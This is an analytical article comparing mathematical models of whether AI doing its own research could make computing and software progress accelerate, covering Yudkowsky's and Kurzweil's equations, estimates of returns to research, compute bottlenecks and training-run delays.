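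Let y be the total time that researchers have experienced, so that s = e^y. Now suppose that the researchers are programs running on the newest chips. When the chips are s times as fast as at the start, the researchers experience s years in each calendar year:

dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives:

y = −ln(C − t)

s = 1/(C − t)

C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, the gap between them shrinks to zero and the speed becomes infinite, so the model breaks down at a definite date, whereas exponential growth at any rate stays finite at every date.

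If the researchers start at human speed, C is the time that human researchers take to make computers e times (about 2.72 times) as fast. For a doubling time of 18 months this is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Adding up the steps gives a longer answer:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The step-by-step sum assumes that researchers move to faster chips only after each full doubling, whereas the equation assumes that they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

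| Computers faster by a factor of | Human researchers | AI researchers, upgraded at each doubling | AI researchers, upgraded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 8 | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 36 months | 26 months |
| 1 million | 30 years | 36 months | 26 months |

The first doubling takes half of the total time, so an observer would see little unusual in the first year. Starting from the recent doubling time of 1.7 years, the trend would reach infinity after 3.4 years if it sped up in steps, or after about 2.5 years if it sped up continuously.

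The infinity is physically impossible, as Yudkowsky says, but removing it changes the forecast less than one might expect. If no chip can run these minds at more than a million times human speed, the model reaches that limit after almost exactly 26 months, and from then on the researchers experience a million years in every calendar year. Yudkowsky argues in the 2013 paper that a millionfold speed-up breaks no law of physics, since signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

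The effect of a research stall depends on when it happens. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which human engineers would have made no progress from 2020 until a breakthrough in 2030. AI researchers would have to do the same ten years of fruitless work, but at their own speed. The stall would last ten calendar years if they had only just reached human speed, but just under two months if they were already running 64 times as fast as people.

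This assumes that everything the research needs speeds up together, including robots, sensors, chip factories and the customers who pay for the chips. Yudkowsky said this would not happen. If physical work set the pace, he would use the progress of sensors and robots in the equation instead of the progress of chips.

The historical data don't follow his curve, and by his account they shouldn't, because people did the research. In 1998, Sandberg tried to fit Moravec's price data with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. He found that the growth was "just superexponential", meaning that it was faster than exponential but not heading for infinity at any particular date.

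### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's short reply to Yudkowsky makes more sense alongside the mathematics in his appendix, which already contains feedback from computers to research. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is computing speed per unit of cost. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and computers help to produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed:

V = c₁W

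dW/dt = c₂V

The constants c₁ and c₂ describe how strong each effect is. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself. The solution is ordinary exponential growth:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil thought the real curve was steeper, because the world was also spending exponentially more on computing. He called these resources N, with N = c₃e^(c₄t), and made the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. The result is a double exponential:

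W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

The growth rate now rises exponentially too, but knowledge stays finite at every date. He also derived a similar curve from the argument that pieces of knowledge gain value from being connected, as the users of a network do. This adds a term of the form W × ln W to the growth of knowledge, which makes it faster than exponential but never infinite.

He also considered an equation that does reach infinity. Making speed merely proportional to knowledge was a conservative assumption, he wrote, because inventions usually multiply each other's effects. A better circuit, a better processor layout and a better algorithm might each double the speed, and together they make it eight times as fast. If every unit of knowledge multiplies the growth rate by C, then:

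dW/dt = C^W

This becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. It is Yudkowsky's equation with different letters, published three years earlier. Kurzweil rejected it because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy, and because the data so far matched a double exponential.

Neither reason is conclusive. Finite resources rule out the infinity but allow a very steep rise before the limit. The data come from a period when people did the research, so they can't show what happens when people no longer do. The match also did not last, since improvements in computing prices soon lagged far behind Kurzweil's curve.

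| Model | Effect of each unit of research on speed | Who does the research | Growth of computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, basic | Adds a fixed amount | Work grows with computing speed | Exponential |
| Kurzweil, with growing resources | Adds a fixed amount | Work grows with computing speed and spending | Double exponential |
| Solomonoff | Adds a fixed percentage | People, plus the AIs that a fixed budget buys | Infinite at a finite date |
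| Yudkowsky | Adds a fixed percentage | AIs running on the newest chips | Infinite at a finite date |

Yudkowsky argues that people thinking at a constant speed produced exponential growth, so researchers whose speed also grew would produce much steeper growth. Kurzweil thinks growth was exponential because better computers had been speeding up the research all along. On his account, AI researchers would continue a feedback that the trend already includes, which would explain why he told Yudkowsky that they would keep Moore's law on track. His account also removes the suspicious coincidence, since chips would have been getting harder to improve throughout the twentieth century while better computers offset the added difficulty.

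Even so, the trend could change under Kurzweil's equations. The constant c₂ measures how much knowledge each unit of computing yields, and in his data, people turned computing into knowledge. If AIs did this twice as well, c₂ would double, and in the basic model the doubling time would halve. The trend would continue as before only if AIs were no better at using computers for research than the people they replaced.

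### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment about how much computers already speed up research. He asked how much the pace of Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the designs.

He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 19 in the first case and fall to 17 in the second. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about a hundred times as fast, so by his guess a hundredfold increase in computing would make research only about 6% faster. By contrast, researchers who ran on the chips would work 64 times as fast if somebody gave them chips from six doublings ahead.

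Kurzweil's basic equations predict a much larger effect at Intel. If V stays fixed at its 1998 level, knowledge grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, and exponential growth stops. Yudkowsky called this kind of answer "way off base".

He was replying to Tim Tyler, who had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler answered that the test left out most of the feedback, because Intel's chips also help the people who write its software, design its other equipment and publish the information its engineers look up. This is a fair point, and it means a test on one company's computers would underestimate the effect.

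Yudkowsky had asked anyone from Intel to correct him. A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering area, replied that he thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chain of circuits allows, and engineers find those chains with physical simulations. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins, but the computers available usually limited how good the simulations could be. Intel could not simply link many old machines together, because few people could write software that used them efficiently. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known Intel depended so heavily on simulating the physics of its chips.

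Jed estimated that, with computers from ten years ahead, Intel could complete a design hundreds of times faster. He did not conclude that Moore's law would speed up as much, because the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process. Engineers improve that process largely through physical experiments, so he assumed that extra computing would not speed up the improvements at all. Intel would probably have used the computers to try more radical designs. This is one former employee's rough estimate, but it shows that a single figure for how much computers speed up "research" can mislead, because they could transform chip design while barely affecting manufacturing.

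In the same discussion, Hanson noted more generally that causes can reinforce each other without making growth accelerate. He could not tell where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one.

If research speed in Yudkowsky's model rises as computing speed to the power f, computing speed reaches infinity after 26/f months. An f of 1 describes researchers who run entirely on the chips. If f is one half, each doubling of chip speed makes research 41% faster, and reaching infinity takes 52 months. His guess about Intel implies an f of about 0.012, which would make the wait roughly 175 years. Feedback that weak would not be visible in a few decades of chip prices.

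Surprisingly, evidence of strong past feedback from the Intel test would therefore make an explosion after AI less likely. If Jed was right and f was already close to 1, Yudkowsky's equation implies that computing speeds should have exploded decades ago, while people were still in charge of the research. They did not, so each unit of research would have to add less than his model assumes, perhaps something closer to Kurzweil's fixed amount. Weak feedback would support Yudkowsky's view that people produced the trend at their own constant speed, and that much faster researchers would break it.

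Both explanations leave out the growing number of people who worked on chips. If the industry needed ever more engineers to keep the doubling time steady, research was getting harder, and neither computers nor a constant human effort can fully explain the trend.

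## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

AI researchers would bend the computing trend upward only if their research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

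Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The two researchers finish the second doubling in six weeks, and four researchers finish the third in about five. Research gets harder in both versions of the example, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The condition for acceleration

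Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of the technology, R is the research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work.

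The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is 1, each unit of research improves the technology by a fixed percentage, however advanced it already is. If φ is 0, each unit adds a fixed amount, which is a smaller percentage as the technology advances. If φ is negative, the amount each unit adds also shrinks as the technology advances.

While people do the research, the effort can grow at its own pace. If A and R both grow at steady rates, the equation requires (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of R. The ratio of the two growth rates is the returns to research:

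r = λ/(1 − φ) = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

So r is the number of times the technology doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles.

If AIs do all the research, and doubling A also doubles the research they can do, then R is proportional to A and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). This growth rate rises over time if φ + λ is more than 1, or equivalently if r is more than 1. The table shows how progress would unfold if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

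| r | φ | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Improvement after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after 41 months |
| 1 | 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1,024-fold |
| 0.5 | −1 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 11-fold |

Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, long before anything becomes infinite, but nobody knows how far away they are.

In 2013 Yudkowsky described similar outcomes as an intelligence "explosion", "combustion" and "fizzle". He compared the question to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built in layers in 1942. Fermi had calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57, and it did. He could make this calculation because he understood uranium atoms well, but researchers don't understand thinking well enough to do the same for AI.

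Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing down, but the software still becomes 32 times as good in about ten months.

### How much harder chips have become to improve

Yudkowsky sets φ to 1 in his model of AI researchers running on ever-faster chips, so he assumes that a constant number of people could keep doubling computer speed at a steady pace forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption on Moore's law and several other cases in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and rejected it.

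"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For companies that also did other things, it uses their patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors. It then divides the total by the earnings of college-educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the transistor count would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

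Returns to research follow from the two growth rates. Doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year, and an 18-fold increase over 43 years is about 7% a year:

r = 35 ÷ 7 = 5

Research effort grew between eight-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending is included, so r is between 4.6 and 7.3. Intel's own research grew 347-fold, which would make r about 2.6, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the company's growth. All of these values of r are well above 1. Forethought also cites earlier estimates by Davidson that use the price of computing instead of the number of transistors. These estimates are about 7 over the long run and about 5 for GPUs from 2006 to 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

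An 18-fold rise in difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion in this model, because it was spread over more than 21 doublings, each of which took only about 14% more research than the one before. AI researchers running on the chips would double in number each time, so each doubling would take about 57% as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, the next three would take 14 months, eight months and four and a half months. The model reaches infinity after 4.7 years, compared with four years if research never got harder.

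Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the paper's title. Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so another doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first one did, and there is no reason to expect it to take the same effort. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this and suggest "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" as a more accurate title. On their figures, a unit of research added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. The percentage gain was smaller because the chip already had about three million times as many transistors. With an r of 5 and λ at 1, φ is 0.8, so past progress helps new research a great deal, but not quite enough to keep the percentage gain per unit of research constant.

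Chips are unusual in this respect. The same method gives an r of about 0.3 for the productivity of the American economy, and between 0.1 and 0.3 for yields of corn, soybeans and wheat. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, but only because the industry increased its research so quickly that it used up ideas sooner.

#### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil claims that AI researchers would merely keep Moore's law on track. This follows from his basic equations, where φ is 0 and λ is 1, so r is exactly 1, but not if r is anywhere near 5. The trend would continue unchanged only if each doubling took twice as much research as the last, and historically each took 14% more.

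According to Kurzweil, better computers had been offsetting the rising difficulty of research all along. Even with those computers, the industry had to increase its research by 7% a year to keep the pace of progress steady. AIs doing research would also have better computers, and their number would grow by 35% a year if progress continued at its old pace. That is much more than the 7% needed, so progress would speed up unless something else, such as the time it takes to build factories, held it back.

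#### Whether the research caused the progress

The calculation assumes that chips improved because companies did more research. The data can't be used to confirm this, because Bloom and colleagues treated the growth in density as a constant 35% a year, which hides whether chips improved faster in years with more research. Replacing research with any other quantity that grew steadily at 7% a year would have given the same r.

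Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examined this problem using Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy. They estimated an r of about 0.25, close to the original figure. But researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so closely since 1948 that the 66 years of data were about as informative about their separate effects as three independent observations. The data could not rule out that research effort had no effect. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other cases in the paper, and they note that earlier critics had questioned the measure of effort for Moore's law in particular.

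It seems unlikely that chips would have improved just as fast without the extra engineers, but the reason to think so is what we know about how companies develop chips, and the statistics add little support. The r of 5 is best treated as an estimate from the historical record that assumes research effort drove the progress.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have also estimated r for software, because better software can increase the number of AI researchers without new chips. If r stayed above 1 while the number of chips stayed fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

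In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson first estimated how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. The doubling times they collected vary widely. The computation needed to train programs to play the video game Dota halved every 25 days, while the data programs needed to learn Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months. For language models, they used Epoch AI's estimate of eight months for training and an estimate of under four months for running costs, though the latter also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on about six months for both.

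Eth and Davidson then needed to know how fast research effort had grown. For image recognition, they used an estimate by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. They warn against relying on this second estimate.

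They reached their own best guess by adjusting such figures. They thought r might be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities as well as lower costs. That gave a range of 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had always gained computing power each year and would not if the stock of chips were fixed. The adjustments are as large as the difference they are meant to resolve, so the final range depends more on judgement than on measurement.

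Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields both begin well below 1.

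| What improved | r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | Bloom and colleagues |
| American productivity | 0.3 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | Forethought |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 | Forethought |
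| The chess program Stockfish | 0.8 | Erdil and colleagues |

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed this evidence. They concluded that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but stressed that the data are limited and the models highly simplified. The review adds little independent support because it relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals include values below 1, so "might not prevent" would be a safer conclusion.

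#### How fast the acceleration would be

Chan and colleagues also calculated how quickly progress would accelerate once AI does all AI research. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives an r of about 1.4, and assumed that training efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

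This result also depends on λ. Each doubling lasts 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, so a lower λ makes the acceleration gentler for the same r. Chan and colleagues used a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That seems optimistic, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more researchers at once. With the same r, a tenfold acceleration takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

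### Problems with the software estimates

Counting researchers or papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Ideas move between fields, so a count for one field leaves out some of the work behind its progress. For example, language models use residual connections, which help information pass through a deep network and owe a lot to work on computer vision. Adding all computer vision papers would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language.

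The resulting error could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true r is higher than an estimate based only on AI companies, because academic research also contributes and has probably grown more slowly. Including academic research would then lower the measured growth in effort for the same progress.

The estimate of r also depends on how it is calculated. Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data for Stockfish, whose developers publish both its playing strength and the number of tests they run each day. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, which implies acceleration. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the program's history, they got 0.83, which implies a slowdown. The simple division works if effort and results have both settled into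 steady growth, which was not true of Stockfish. Its progress included a big jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

#### More computing power every year

AI companies also gave their researchers more computing power every year, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates of r too high, especially because some improvements, such as the transformer, help mainly in large models.

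Ho and Whitfill tried to account for this with figures from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. They guessed that computing took two-thirds of the research budget and weighted the two inputs accordingly. They estimated that r was just below 1, even with computing power still growing.

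If computing power stopped growing, only the third of the input that comes from researchers could increase. In the simplest model of how the two inputs combine, this cuts every estimate to a third of its value, so even the 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. How much researchers depend on experiments that need many chips is a separate question, but the published estimates above 1 all come from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

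#### A short record and an uncertain target

The OpenAI figures cover only three years, compared with 43 for chips. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, not yearly figures, so they had to assume software progressed at a constant pace. If reasoning models sped it up, as they think possible, that assumption is wrong and the equation doesn't fit the actual trend.

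Jones designed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Economists have never tested it on anything close to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so it predicts that a sudden, enormous increase in their number would produce enormous progress almost at once.

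It is also unclear what A should measure. How many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run depends on how efficiently the software runs, but most estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently developers can train models. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both. More efficient training can also produce a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one, and the calculation then has to assume how many extra researchers a gain in ability is worth. The true r could be much higher than the estimates if one brilliant researcher can do what a huge number of mediocre ones can't. But ability may have improved more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

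The evidence that r is above 1 is therefore much stronger for chips than for software, although AI could act on its own discoveries soonest in software. Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing data will not settle the question. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software.

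## Limits set by experiments, chip production and time

High returns to research speed up progress only if researchers can put each discovery to use quickly. An AI system can use an improvement to its own tools the same day, but if it designs a better chip, it has to wait for a factory to make the chip. So the feedback could be strong but slow, depending on which part of the technology the AI improves.

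### Three loops

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI could write better software for existing chips, design better chips, or help produce more chips.

| Loop | Steps | Usual delay | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Think of a change, test it, train or adjust a model, put it to work | Seconds to months | Thinking, coding, choosing and analysing tests |
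| Better chips | Design the circuits, check them, manufacture them, install them | Years, or decades for a new way of printing circuits | Mostly designing and checking |
| More chip factories | Raise money, build, install machines, reduce defects | Several years | Planning and fault-finding, and construction if robots improve |

Only the second loop directly changes price-performance. More factories increase the supply of chips, but they lower chip prices only indirectly, by ending shortages or reducing profit margins. Better software doesn't change price-performance.

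A forecaster who watches only chip prices could miss rapid progress in software. That progress might even raise chip prices. If new software made every chip ten times as useful, companies would pay more for chips, so a dollar would buy fewer operations than before.

A surge would probably also start in software. As Chan and colleagues point out, a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, while hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. But the third loop already operates through the market. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better models let an AI company grow and buy more chips, which it then uses to make better models.

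### More researchers with the same chips

The software loop needs chips, though not new factories, because researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether the method works. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed, most of them may have to wait for chips to run their experiments, a limit known as the compute bottleneck.

How bad it is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). A standard formula is:

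research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computation available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or artificial, and γ is the weight on computation. If σ is 0, computation and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, γ is one half, and AI raises L to 100 while K stays at 1. With σ at 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1:

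research effort = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 1.98

A hundred times as many researchers don't quite double the effort. With σ at 2, the exponent is one half:

research effort = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
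| 2 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, there is always a ceiling on how fast research can go. Progress can then keep accelerating indefinitely only if φ, the effect of past progress on new research, is above 1. But then a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find fairly implausible. A large temporary speed-up is still possible with σ below 1. If σ is 0.9, research could become hundreds of times as fast before the ceiling mattered much.

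Sceptics have borrowed values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which puts the ceiling at about five times the present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says that economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present pace, and gives several reasons to doubt that they apply to AI research. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply the number of researchers many thousands of times. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful.

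These are good reasons to doubt the borrowed numbers, but they don't yield a better estimate. Forethought settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1, partly because, after talking to AI researchers, it finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. In effect, it guesses the answer and works back to the parameter. Forethought also says that the choice of σ within this range makes little difference until the number of researchers has grown about 100,000-fold. But by its own formula, a thousandfold increase makes research about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1, a roughly threefold difference.

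### Two estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, mostly between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the computation used for training. The idea is to watch how a company reacts when computation gets cheaper relative to wages. If the price falls by 10% and the company increases its computation per employee by more than 10%, it is replacing people with computation quite freely, and σ is above 1. In symbols:

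ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computation)

On this version, σ came out at 2.58, so a shortage of chips would be no great obstacle.

The second version counts experiments instead of operations, because useful tests may have to grow as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu divided the computation for research by the computation for training to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They then estimated σ between researchers and those experiments at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

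| Data used | σ, counting computation | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The same events support opposite answers about whether companies can substitute computation for labor. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But training runs grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with more labor.

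Neither estimate is reliable. In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, the first estimate drops to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although they describe the results as similar in all their checks. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to exclude 1.

The data on research computation are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024 at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, and they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computation and final training runs took 10%. The level of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but any change in it over time does. A constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments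 in the data, although the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number.

Both of them later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests tests that would be cheaper than giving teams of people random budgets. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of AI taking over research, leaves the role of experimental computation to future work.

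### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The disagreement is mostly about how large an experiment must be to be useful. A fixed stock of chips allows a huge number of tests if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but only a few if they have to test each idea at nearly full size.

Researchers can learn from small tests. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. A company that can work at that scale can run 1,000 experiments with the computation needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu answer that a fixed reduction in the size of experiments doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments increases once and then levels off while the number of researchers keeps rising. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller tests,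 first at a thousandth of full size, then at a ten-thousandth, and so on. They would also have to predict which new designs will work at full size, which is harder than predicting how a familiar design will improve. For example, a small test could easily have missed most of the transformer's advantage.

Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu reply that the frontier model improves too. A company with enough chips for ten full-size runs before the improvement can still do only ten afterwards, although each run now produces a better model. Both points are correct, because efficiency gains allow more experiments on models as good as today's but no more on the best model the company could build.

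Forethought's best evidence against the bottleneck is that algorithms did not improve more slowly over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and so reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, since progress would then have slowed as the number of experiments fell. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because a growing number of researchers could have made up for some of the lost experiments. Some of the measured progress may also have come from larger scale.

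Better judgement would also help. Automated researchers could find bugs before a test starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare each result with everything already known. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Sceptics accept that such gains are possible but expect them to run out, because even when every experiment is as informative as it can be, new ideas still get harder to find and each one needs more experiments than the last.

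Some improvements hardly need large experiments, such as better instructions for a model or a better "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that these improvements alone would take research very far. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve for a while, but the underlying model stays the same.

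Chan and colleagues fairly call the evidence on the bottleneck mixed. In its 2025 note, Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion after allowing for the bottleneck. It defined such an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. The range is wide mostly because so little is known about σ.

### Training runs take time

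Even with plenty of chips, a company must finish training a model before the model can help build the next one. Chan and colleagues say the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of a feedback loop its generation time, and shows that this time changes the mathematics of an explosion.

Models that reach infinity treat improvement as continuous, so each small gain starts helping at once. Suppose progress is proportional to the square of the present level, A, with three months as the unit of time:

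dA/dt = A²

Starting from 1, A becomes infinite after three months. If researchers instead have to finish a three-month run before they can use any of the gain, the rule becomes:

next A = A + A²

A is then 2 after three months, 6 after six months, 42 after nine months and 1,806 after a year. It never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of runs fit into any period. But it passes 3 million after 15 months, so progress can be fast despite a fixed delay if each generation gains enough.

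Ord proves that a model with separate generations reaches infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each generation took half as long as the last, starting at 90 days, infinitely many would fit into 180 days, as in Yudkowsky's model of ever-faster chips. Generation time could certainly shrink, but Ord expects it to reach some minimum. Progress would then speed up while generations were getting shorter, settle into fast but steady exponential growth once they reached that minimum, and finally level off.

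A company might also avoid the wait by improving a trained model instead of starting again. Or it could use more efficient methods to reach the same ability in a shorter run, though it would give up the better model that a full-length run would have produced. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much either approach could help. If each training run took at least ten days, a company could still train up to 36 generations of models a year, so training time seems more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

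### What AI has done for chips so far

AI already helps design chips, though the measured gains are modest. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the program, now called AlphaChip, for several generations of its TPU. For the v6e, it reported wires about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Shorter wires can save power and time, but shortening them by 6% does not make computing 6% cheaper.

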